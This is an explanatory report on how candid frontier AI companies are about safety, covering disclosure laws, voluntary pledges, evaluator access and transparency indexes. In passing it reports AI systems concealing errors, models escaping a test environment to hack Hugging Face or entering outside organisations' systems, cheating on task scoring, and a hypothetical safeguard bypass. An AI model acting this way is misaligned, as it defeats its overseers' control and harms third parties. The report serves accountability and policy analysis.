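# How candid frontier AI companies are about safety, and what insiders and court records can show

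## What candour means for a frontier AI company

Frontier AI companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Their staff test new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. They also build safeguards against misuse and decide whether a model is fit for release. The people who know most about a model's dangers therefore work for the company that sells it, and that company largely decides how much outsiders see of its tests, safeguards and release decisions.

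The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats this imbalance in information as a separate problem for policymakers that would remain even if the science of AI were settled. Developers know which data went into a model, which safety problems came up during development and how the model did on internal tests, and they keep much of that to themselves. There are good reasons for some of this secrecy, since publishing details of training data can help competitors and make a model less secure. The law does little to close the gap, because the United States has no broad rule requiring developers to tell the public about dangerous model behaviour (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*).

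A frontier AI company is candid when it gives safety-relevant information to the people entitled to it, truthfully, in time, and consistently from one audience to the next. Information is safety-relevant if it would change an informed outsider's view of the harm the company's models could do, or of how well the company controls them. A company can meet some of the requirements for candour and fail others. For example, it might publish an accurate account of a failed safeguard a year after the failure, or give its board one estimate of a risk and its customers a lower one. A candid company can still keep secrets, because not everyone is entitled to all information.

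A bill that the House of Commons sent to the House of Lords in July 2026 would require British public authorities and officials to assist inquiries and inquests with candour. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026), officials who hold relevant information would have to come forward without waiting for a request. Once the inquiry had directed them to help, they would also have to point out whatever is likely to be especially significant, correct errors and omissions, and act promptly and without favouring their own position. The bill is not yet law and would cover few AI companies, but the same standard can be applied to them, and a company that disclosed many documents without pointing out the most important one would not meet it.

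### What there is to tell, and to whom

Safety-relevant information falls into six rough kinds, and the people with the best claim to it differ from kind to kind.

| Kind of information | What an outsider would want to learn | Main audiences |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | How well the model does at dangerous tasks, and under what test conditions | Board, regulators, evaluators, public |
| Safeguards and their failures | What stands in the way of misuse, and who has got past it | Board, safety staff, evaluators; customers in outline |
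| Incidents | When a model deceived a user, broke a restriction or did damage | Regulators, anyone affected, public |
| Models used only inside the company | What work they do, and how closely people watch them | Staff, regulators, evaluators; public in outline |
| Security breaches | What the intruders took or could have taken | Board, staff, authorities, affected customers |
| Release decisions | Who approved the release, on what evidence, over whose objections | Board, staff, regulators |

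Incidents make the news most often. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six under a new framework for reporting misalignment, which is behaviour that departs from what a model's developers intended. In some of the cases, AI systems had concealed errors, according to The Irish Times' *‘You do not answer to corporations or governments’* (2026).

Outsiders find it much harder to assess models that a company uses only internally, because they cannot test them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists questions about models that do sensitive internal jobs, such as writing research code or generating training data. The questions include how long the models run without a person steering them (seconds, hours or days), what share of the changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and whether anyone has checked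 if a model can fool the systems that monitor it. The answers matter because a misaligned or compromised model in such a job could distort safety research or poison the data that trains its successor.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) offered an early scheme in which developers report safety-critical information to governments and to one another, while independent experts receive the key parts and advise both. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out who sees the company's risk reports and in how much detail. The chief executive and a designated officer approve each report and decide whether the assessment is good enough to go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, then receive the report with the internal feedback on it. At least 200 employees see the complete report, other regular staff see a lightly redacted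 version, and the public gets a version with further redactions. The board ordinarily learns of the decision after the executives have made it. Its approval and the trust's are required only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose much of the risk anyway.

Evidence about a company's candour towards its board settles little about its candour towards the public, and vice versa. Evaluators are another audience, and candour towards them depends as much on giving access as on what the company says. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a British AI safety institute for testing. Such a refusal involves no false statement, but it leaves the institute and anyone who relies on its findings with less information.

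### The documents companies publish

Most public information comes in three types of document. A system card, which some companies call a model card, accompanies a model and describes its tests, risks and safeguards. The contents vary a good deal. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), a comparison of such documents, found the most extensive safety testing in OpenAI's card for GPT-5, with biological risk assessments, tests for deception and attempts by several outside organisations to make the model misbehave. Anthropic's card for Claude 4.5 gave the most detailed account of the system as a whole, including investigations of whether the model cheats on the scoring of its tasks.

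A safety framework is a standing policy that names the dangerous capabilities a company tests for and the steps it will take if it finds them. Google DeepMind wrote in its framework that, if a model poses a serious unmitigated risk to public safety, "we aim to share relevant information with appropriate government authorities", and then listed what that information "may include". The phrase "aim to" falls just short of a promise, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the commitment half marks because it was vague.

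The risk report, the newest of the three, is a company's published argument about how much danger its models pose at a given time. A system card mostly presents findings about one model, while a risk report is supposed to combine capabilities, threats and safeguards into an overall judgement and explain why the benefits justify the remaining risk. Anthropic issued the first one under its current policy in February 2026 and plans another every three to six months, whether or not it has released a new model. Anthropic says it intends to be "direct, candid, and informative", though the February report's table of contents includes the entry "Appendix redacted".

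### Candour and quantity

That February report runs to about a hundred pages, and some system cards are longer, but a company can publish hundreds of pages and still omit the fact that matters. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which describes a system for summarising how developers report their tests, warns that its own completeness scores could invite "safetywashing", in which a developer presents a high score as proof of good testing when the score reflects only how fully the developer has filled in the documentation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says that public information rarely lets a reader work out the precise conditions of a test, or whether someone softened or withheld a bad result.

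Omissions are easiest to spot when the company has promised the missing item. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that in September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including one on loss of control. Without such a promise, outsiders can notice that a fact is missing only if they already know it. A company can also mislead readers by where it puts information. If the launch announcement calls a model the company's safest yet and the main exception is on page 140 of the card, most readers will come away with the wrong idea, even though every sentence may be true.

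The amount a company publishes still has some value. Charnock and colleagues point out that published detail gives outsiders a record against which to check later claims. Outsiders can more easily catch a company in a false claim if it has published numbers than if it has kept to generalities. A long document deserves closer scrutiny, and the company deserves some credit for exposing itself to that scrutiny.

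### Four explanations for silence

An outsider who learns that a company left something out needs to test three explanations before concluding that the company hid it. The company may not have known, it may have known but thought the matter unimportant, or it may have had a legitimate reason for secrecy, such as security, privacy, trade secrets or legal advice.

Suppose a company releases a chatbot in March with a 180-page system card reporting that its safeguards blocked 99 per cent of requests for help with biological weapons. In June, a newspaper reveals that in February a contractor had found a way of phrasing such requests that got through four times out of ten. The card doesn't mention the finding, and outsiders can't tell which of four explanations is true. An executive may have read the finding and cut the paragraph from a draft. The card's writers may never have opened the bug tracker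 where it was recorded. The engineers may have fixed the flaw within a week and considered it routine, one of dozens that month. Or the fix may have only half worked, and the company left the finding out because publishing it would have given attackers a usable method.

Internal records would help distinguish these possibilities. Earlier drafts of the card are relevant to the first, the tracker's access logs to the second, and the engineers' messages to the third. For the fourth, it helps to know whether the company told anyone in confidence. A company with a real security concern can report that a weakness exists without publishing the method, and it can give the details to a regulator or an evaluator under a confidentiality agreement. Charnock and colleagues recommend roughly this split for internal models, with summaries for the public and sensitive details for trusted third parties. If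 the company told no one, security is a less convincing explanation, though fear of leaks might account for some of the silence.

Anthropic lists legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy as grounds for redacting its risk reports, but it weakens the list by saying that its reasons are not limited to these. It also promises to acknowledge each redaction and to try to justify it briefly, which helps because readers who can see a gap can at least ask about it. Embarrassment is rightly not one of the four grounds. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a company may fear scrutiny if it admits that its models work with little human oversight, and that summaries cannot fully remove this fear. They answer that companies benefit from dealing with such problems early. Even if they are wrong about that, a company that withholds a fact because regulators would dislike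 it belongs under the first explanation.

A company may fail to disclose even a serious event because it does not know about it. *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts how Anthropic found in late July 2026 that its models had got into the systems of outside organisations during tests going back to April. Anthropic found this only after a competitor's disclosure prompted it to search its own transcripts. A company cannot disclose what it has not yet discovered, so the delay before the discovery was a failure of monitoring rather than of candour, and possibly a worse one.

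Judgements of importance are harder to assess. In 2023 a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI employees discussed their work and took details about the design of the company's technology, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. Executives told staff at a company-wide meeting that April and also told the board, but they did not tell the public. The story came out in July 2024. Jackson (2024) reports in *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* that executives kept the breach private because the hacker had stolen nothing about customers or partners. According to Fox Business' *Hacker accessed OpenAI's internal AI details in 2023 breach*, they did not inform law enforcement because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no known links to a foreign government.

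The company appears to have thought the matter unimportant to outsiders. Some employees disagreed and feared that a foreign state could exploit the same weakness. A company with something to hide might well have given the same reasons, but it probably wouldn't have told its entire staff. Most likely, the executives judged importance by harm to customers, while an outsider worried about the theft of powerful models would have judged it by how easily the hacker got in.

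### Where the evidence comes from

Published documents are good evidence of what a company was willing to state on a given date. Outside investigations can go further if the investigators get access to records and staff, though how much further depends on the terms of that access. Brundage and colleagues rank audits on four levels of assurance and consider only the highest able to rule out significant deception by the company. The top two levels are not yet feasible. Directors, executives and staff can describe what happened in private meetings, and sometimes the dispute is about candour itself, as when OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive in 2023. Court records add sworn testimony and internal messages that nobody wrote for publication, though opposing lawyers choose which of them to present.

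With any of these, it helps to ask how the speaker knows. Firsthand knowledge is what a witness saw or heard directly; secondhand knowledge is what someone else told the witness. The same person can have both. An employee who sat in OpenAI's meeting in April 2023 knows firsthand what the executives announced there. But unless the employee took part in the decision not to call the police, he or she knows the reasons for it only from the executives. Firsthand witnesses can still lie or misremember. A secondhand report can be accurate, but the listener has to trust one more person.

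The explanation for OpenAI's public silence about the breach comes from anonymous sources who spoke to *The New York Times*. In an email to TechRepublic, a company spokesperson said only that OpenAI had told its board and employees the year before, and had found and fixed the underlying problem. Jackson and Fox Business both repeat the newspaper's account of the executives' reasoning, so they don't independently confirm it.

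## What companies must disclose and what they have promised

A company's silence counts against it only if it had a duty to disclose the missing fact to someone, so outsiders need a list of disclosure duties to judge that silence. The list should record which companies and models each duty covers, who must receive the information, by when, and what happens if the company doesn't provide it. Some duties come from laws and others from the company's own promises. The two overlap in California, where state law requires the largest developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish.

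### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the relevant duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are all well above that threshold.

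A large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it identifies and addresses catastrophic risks from its models, uses outside assessors, and handles models used inside the company. Under the statute, a risk is catastrophic only if a model could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. The definition therefore excludes a chatbot that harms users in separate incidents, even if it harms more than 50 people in total.

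The company largely chooses what its framework promises, but it must then comply with the framework. It must also review the framework every year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days.

A large developer must publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must summarise the risk assessments the framework requires, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A system card that includes all of this is sufficient. The company may redact only trade secrets, material that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and anything that other laws forbid it to publish. Anthropic's own policy, by contrast, has an open-ended list of grounds for redaction. The company must describe and justify each redaction as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted text for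 five years.

Other information goes only to the state. A large developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. Every frontier developer, large or not, must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The statute exempts these documents from California's public records law, so the public cannot obtain them. From January 2027 the office will give the legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymised, combined information about incidents.

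The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. It covers injury or death after someone steals or tampers with model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), injury or death after a loss of control, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true. An incident without such harm counts only if a model deceived its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and in a way that materially raised catastrophic risk. In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. SB 53 required OpenAI to report the attack only if it injured someone, did a billion dollars' worth of damage, or fell under the deception clause. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that a month later OpenAI asked California to strengthen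 the law, which it had once opposed.

SB 53 also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or how they manage that risk. Large developers must also not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban does not cover statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. It matters most where a company has no duty to publish. The company can lawfully keep quiet about a weakness, but it can still break the law by publishing a statement that the weakness makes misleading.

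A frontier developer may not use a contract or policy to stop "covered employees" from reporting a violation of the act or a specific and substantial catastrophic danger, and may not retaliate if they do. Covered employees are those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who finds a problem while working on something else must rely on California's general whistleblower law. The act protects reports to the Attorney General, federal authorities, and people inside the company with authority over the employee or the problem, but not reports to journalists. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, with monthly updates to the person who used it and quarterly reports to officers and directors. If an employee sues and shows that a protected report contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing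 evidence that it would have done the same without the report.

The act penalizes only large developers. Penalties run up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the Attorney General can sue for them. These sums are trivial for such companies, and a public finding that one of them had misled people about safety would probably hurt it more.

### Allegations against OpenAI

The Midas Project has twice publicly accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. In February 2026 the watchdog pointed to GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards at that level against a model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put them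 in place before release.

OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It read the framework as requiring the safeguards only when high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" the ability to work independently for long periods, which it believed the model lacked. It conceded that the wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive test for such autonomy, so it relied on proxy tests and its own experts' judgement. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

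An outsider cannot settle this from the published documents alone, but the timing of the clarification counts somewhat against OpenAI. The company explained its reading in the safety report released with the model, though it could have corrected the framework earlier. Because OpenAI wrote the framework, it should not get much benefit from the ambiguity.

The September 2026 accusation is easier to check. In May, OpenAI had published a Frontier Governance Framework, as SB 53 requires. Forlini reports that it commits the company to assessing each new model for cyber offence, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, and to assigning each category a risk tier from one to three. The system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contain no such tiers. OpenAI again said it was confident that it was complying. It said that its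 approach is based on a different document, its Preparedness Framework, and that the governance framework explains how its practices fit particular regulations.

That reply doesn't explain the missing tiers. If OpenAI made the assessments, SB 53 required it to summarise them and their results in the transparency report. If it didn't make them, it failed to follow its own framework. The Midas Project adds that the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control, so the results OpenAI did publish don't cover that risk. Based on what is public, this is the stronger of the watchdog's two complaints, though OpenAI might have an answer it hasn't published, such as a later schedule for the tiers.

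The Attorney General's office told Nolan in February that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. In November, after a dispute about its subpoenas, the state sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws rather than SB 53. The case shows that a company can be sued over its safety statements without an SB 53 penalty claim in the caption. The omission doesn't show that the state thinks OpenAI complied with SB 53, since California's unfair competition law also covers business practices that other statutes forbid.

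### New York's RAISE Act

New York's equivalent, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, does not take effect until 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025. On 27 March 2026 she signed amendments that closely track California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that the act now covers the same models as California's law. It also uses the same $500 million revenue threshold for large developers, who will have to file disclosures with the state, publish and follow their safety frameworks, and report safety incidents.

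Reporting speed is the difference that matters most for candour. A developer will have 72 hours to report an incident in New York, against 15 days in California, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The New York Department of Financial Services also gets broad power to write and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), so the duties could grow without a new statute. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Hochul's announcement of the act, so a repeat offender risks more in New York than in California.

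Federal policy could weaken both states' laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider obstacles to a light national standard, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order does not repeal state laws, and SB 53 remains in force, though under its own terms it does not apply where federal law preempts it.

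### The European Union's duties

The EU AI Act covers providers of general-purpose models on the European market, wherever they are based. Its lighter duties apply to many more companies than California's do. Every provider must publish a summary of the content it used for training. Providers must also give technical documentation to businesses that build on their models, with an exception for some open-source models. On request, they must give the full technical file, which includes test results, to the EU's AI Office or a national authority.

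Providers of models with "systemic risk" have heavier duties. The law presumes a model has the relevant capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that condition or of learning that it will. The provider must also test the model, including by deliberately attacking it, reduce the risks, protect the model against theft, and report serious incidents to the authorities without undue delay.

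The Commission's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, makes these general duties specific. Signing is voluntary and gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signatories send the AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model, normally by the time the model goes on sale. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

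Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only if, and only as far as, this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may leave out sensitive material. A company could therefore be fully candid with the AI Office while telling the public little. The act also excludes models that a company uses only for research or development before putting them on the market, which may leave out some experiments like those that led to the Hugging Face attack.

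These duties have applied since August 2025, with two more years for models that were already on the market. The Commission gained the power to fine providers only in August 2026, so there is not yet much of a record of its use. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### Thresholds and training compute

California, New York and the EU all use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, to decide which models need the closest attention. A common estimate for a language model multiplies six by the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and by the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. A model with 200 billion parameters and 50 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10^25 operations, which is well above the EU threshold but below California's. California's definition expressly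 counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and receives rewards. If the developer then used another 5 × 10^25 operations on reinforcement learning, the total would reach 1.1 × 10^26 and California's SB 53 would apply.

Compute is useful as a threshold because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when nobody knows what the model will be able to do. But the threshold works only as long as dangerous abilities need that much compute, and in December 2026 Anthropic published evidence that they may not. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong forum post, Anthropic co-founder Sam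 McCandlish clarified that this figure includes reinforcement learning and other work after the initial training. Anthropic was therefore counting compute much as SB 53 does.

SB 53 therefore probably required no transparency report for most of the year's new Claude models, which would make their system cards voluntary under California law. The statute encourages but does not require developers to report critical incidents involving smaller models. Its ban on false statements also concerns frontier models, so it might not apply to a misleading sentence about a smaller one. The EU's threshold is lower, and a Claude model trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations would still be presumed to pose systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold.

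Anthropic's disclosure covers only "most" of its models, so larger ones could still bring the company under SB 53. A commenter on backslashN's post guessed that Mythos and Fable, two of Anthropic's most capable models, might be among them. One model above the act's threshold is enough to make Anthropic a frontier developer. Its safety staff would then have the act's whistleblower protection even for dangers from smaller models, because that part of the statute covers general-purpose models of any size.

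Outsiders had no reliable way to work any of this out. Companies usually keep compute figures secret for competitive reasons, and McCandlish said that people outside Anthropic had generally overestimated them, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. Anyone accusing a company of breaking SB 53 must therefore first establish that the model is large enough for the law to apply, and the simplest way is to ask the company. In the replies that Nolan quotes, OpenAI did not argue that GPT-5.3-Codex was too small. California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 2027 whether to update the law's definitions, and must consider, among other things, outsiders' ability to check them.

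Anthropic deserves credit for the disclosure, which gave information to competitors and exposed a gap in a law it had supported. McCandlish said that the company had been proposing a threshold of 10^25 since June, and that the change would probably cover more of its own models than of most rivals'. He also said that the Hugging Face incident fell outside regulation because of reliance on the 10^26 threshold. That claim needs more support, because IT之家 also reports him saying that Anthropic does not know how much compute other developers use.

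### Voluntary promises

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised to be open about how they implemented the frameworks, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit. In those cases they were to give the details to trusted bodies such as their home governments. Outsiders could easily check whether the companies had published frameworks by the deadline. SB 53 and the European code have since made frameworks a legal matter for the largest developers, and the Seoul text is now useful mainly for judging what companies did before the end of 2025.

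The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is looser. President Trump signed it with six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. It had no deadlines until a meeting on 3 December. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each company now has until 31 December to set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and to hire an outside auditor to do the same, with no penalty for missing the deadline. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the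 White House is considering whether to give the accord legal force.

Meeting the December deadline would be better evidence of the company's follow-through than of its candour, because a company can hire an auditor and still tell the public nothing. Outsiders would want to know the auditor's name, what records it can see, who receives its findings and whether it may publish them. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) answered some of these questions in advance by announcing that a team from the non-profit evaluator METR had begun to receive "employee-like access" and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments.

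After Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise on 12 September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes the key phrase as "employee level" access. That would ordinarily mean continuing access to the company's work, well beyond a few days with a finished model before release. Within a week, a letter backed by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, set out conditions for such arrangements at both companies, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026). OpenAI followed up on 22 September, saying that outside groups could assess models during training, but it named no partner and set no terms of access, according to Constantin's *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during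 training* (2026).

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as partners and set out protocols for on-site work, discussions with employees, disputes and publication. NPR found the pilot much more restrictive than what Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of partners but argued that the pilot falls short of the pledge. He also pointed out that OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling the White House accord without mentioning what Altman had said.

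OpenAI has not yet kept Altman's promise, but he set no deadline and the company calls the pilot a first phase, so it is too early to say that he has broken it. The switch to a weaker commitment as the standard is a reason to keep the original wording on the list. METR now works inside both OpenAI and Anthropic, so it is unusually well placed to say how the access compares, if its agreements allow.

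The list below is current as of early December 2026. For some of the most important entries, an outsider has almost no chance of seeing a breach without help from an employee, a regulator or a court.

| Duty or promise | Audience | Deadline | How an outsider could detect a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53: publish a safety framework and follow it | Public | Yearly review; material changes within 30 days | Compare saved versions of the framework, and check each promise against the system cards |
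| SB 53: transparency report | Public | By the release of a frontier model | Look for every assessment that the framework promises; confirm that the model is above 10^26 |
| SB 53: summaries of risk from internal use | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or the company's own reasonable schedule | Hardly possible without a leak, a whistleblower or a lawsuit |
| SB 53: critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services; another authority if life is in danger | 15 days; 24 hours if the danger is imminent | Establish when the company discovered the incident, then ask whether and when it reported |
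| SB 53: no materially false or misleading statements | Everyone | Always | Compare public statements with outside tests, internal records and testimony |
| SB 53: no gagging of safety staff or retaliation against them | Covered employees | Always | Read employment and exit contracts; follow retaliation suits |
| RAISE Act: incident reports | New York authorities | 72 hours, from 1 January 2027 | Compare with the date of any public disclosure |
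| EU act and code: framework and model reports | AI Office; summaries for the public where necessary | Normally by the time the model goes on sale | Look for the summaries; only the AI Office can check the full reports |
| EU act and code: serious incidents | AI Office and national authorities | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days for signatories | Compare news of an incident with any statement from the authorities |
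| Seoul commitments: safety frameworks | Public | February 2025 | Check the date of the first published version |
| White House accord: internal team and outside auditor | The company and its auditor; nothing certain for the public | 31 December 2026 | Ask the company to name the auditor and describe its access |
| Altman's promise: "employee level" access | Independent evaluators | None | Ask the evaluators what they can see, and whether they may say so |

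## Measuring how much each company publishes

Two published indexes try to measure whether a company is more open than its rivals, or more open than it used to be, which checking its duties one at a time doesn't show. The Foundation Model Transparency Index counts how many of 100 specific facts a company discloses about its main model. For the AI Safety Index, a panel of experts grades companies' safety practices, and part of the grade is for sharing information.

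### How the Foundation Model Transparency Index works

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies that build foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that people can adapt to many tasks. The index has 100 indicators, each a yes-or-no question worth one point. Of these, 34 cover what went into the model, such as training data and computing power, 30 cover the model itself, including its abilities, risks, safeguards and release, and 36 cover what happens after release, such as who uses the model and how the company handles misuse. Each indicator comes with a sample answer and notes on what a sufficient answer must contain.

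In April 2025 the researchers asked 23 companies to write a report answering every question about their flagship model. Seven did, including Google, Meta and OpenAI. For six others, including Anthropic and xAI, the researchers compiled the reports themselves from company websites, model cards, papers and regulatory filings. They also had an AI agent search the same sources and checked what it found. The other ten companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Apple, declined or did not reply, and received no score.

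Two researchers then scored every answer independently. They agreed on 89.4 per cent of the 1,300 decisions and settled the rest by discussion. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), which hosts the index, publishes each company's answers with the score and the reason for it. The scoring can be strict. CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* shows that Google did not get the point for explaining how it acquires training data, partly because it introduced its list with "for example", so a reader could not tell whether the list was complete. Google did get a point for naming its web crawler and explaining how websites can opt out.

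Finally, each company saw its draft scores and had a week to respond, though many then exchanged emails and met with the researchers. Companies clarified or corrected about 19 answers on average, and the average score rose by nearly ten points. This increase is about a quarter of the final average, so a company's score depends a good deal on how much time its staff spend responding.

### The 2025 scores

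The 13 companies averaged just under 41 out of 100, compared with 58 for the companies in the 2024 edition. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney tied for last with 14. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35 and Meta 31.

IBM's score shows that a company can answer nearly all the questions and stay in business, but IBM is in an easier position than the frontier companies. It put the total cost of one of its Granite 3 models at $10 million, and it sells to businesses, which want to know what they are buying. Stanford has partnerships with IBM and Google, which Wan and colleagues disclose. They say the partnerships did not affect the results, and readers can check the published answers.

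The total can mislead readers interested mainly in safety, as a comparison of OpenAI and Google shows. Under one indicator, a company earns a point if it tested for risks before release and published the results at the same time as the model. OpenAI earned the point for o3, but Google did not earn it for Gemini 2.5. Every company except Midjourney earned the equivalent point for tests of ability. Google therefore published test results on Gemini 2.5's abilities at launch, but not on its risks.

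Another indicator is whether the company names the outside parties it hired to assess risks. OpenAI named them, but Google did not. A third is whether the company has measured how well its safeguards work and published the results. OpenAI was one of only three companies to earn this point. Google earned a separate point for listing its safeguards but did not show how effective they were. Both companies earned the point for describing how they protect their models from theft.

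OpenAI scored seven on the ten indicators covering risks and safeguards, and Google scored three. Google's overall score was still six points higher because it disclosed more about other subjects, including the sources of its training data and its process for releasing models. Those ten indicators are a better measure of candour about safety than the total score.

### How much of the fall is real

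Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports a 17-point fall in a year, but the two years' scores are not directly comparable because the researchers changed the test. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, while 55 were new and 36 were adapted from old ones, often with stricter requirements. For example, a company could earn a point in 2024 with an incomplete description of what its model could do, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for in the later stages of development.

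The set of companies changed too. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* covered 14 developers, and only nine of them appeared again. The four newcomers, DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney, scored 32, 26, 14 and 14, which lowered the average. The average score of the nine companies in both editions fell by about six points, from about 55 to about 49, which is roughly a third of the headline fall.

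The changes behind that average varied widely. Meta lost 29 points and the French company Mistral lost 37, while the other seven companies together gained slightly because of large rises at IBM and the business-software company Writer. Part of Mistral's fall reflects a change of product, since the 2024 edition scored a model that anyone could download and the 2025 edition scored one that Mistral kept closed. The frontier companies fell by more than the overall average, losing a mean of 13.5 points (Anthropic lost 5, Google 6, OpenAI 14 and Meta 29). Some of this must come from the stricter questions, but it's impossible to tell how much from the scores alone.

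Who wrote each report also matters. Reports that companies wrote themselves averaged 54 points, while those the researchers compiled averaged 25. A company writing its own report can reveal facts that no search would find. All nine returning companies wrote their own in 2024, but Anthropic and Mistral did not in 2025. That may explain some of the points they lost, although Anthropic did discuss its draft scores with the researchers. Companies that decline to write a report may also simply be less open. On six indicators based on public information, such as a change log or downloadable model weights, they averaged 3.5 points, compared with 4.6 for the companies that wrote their own.

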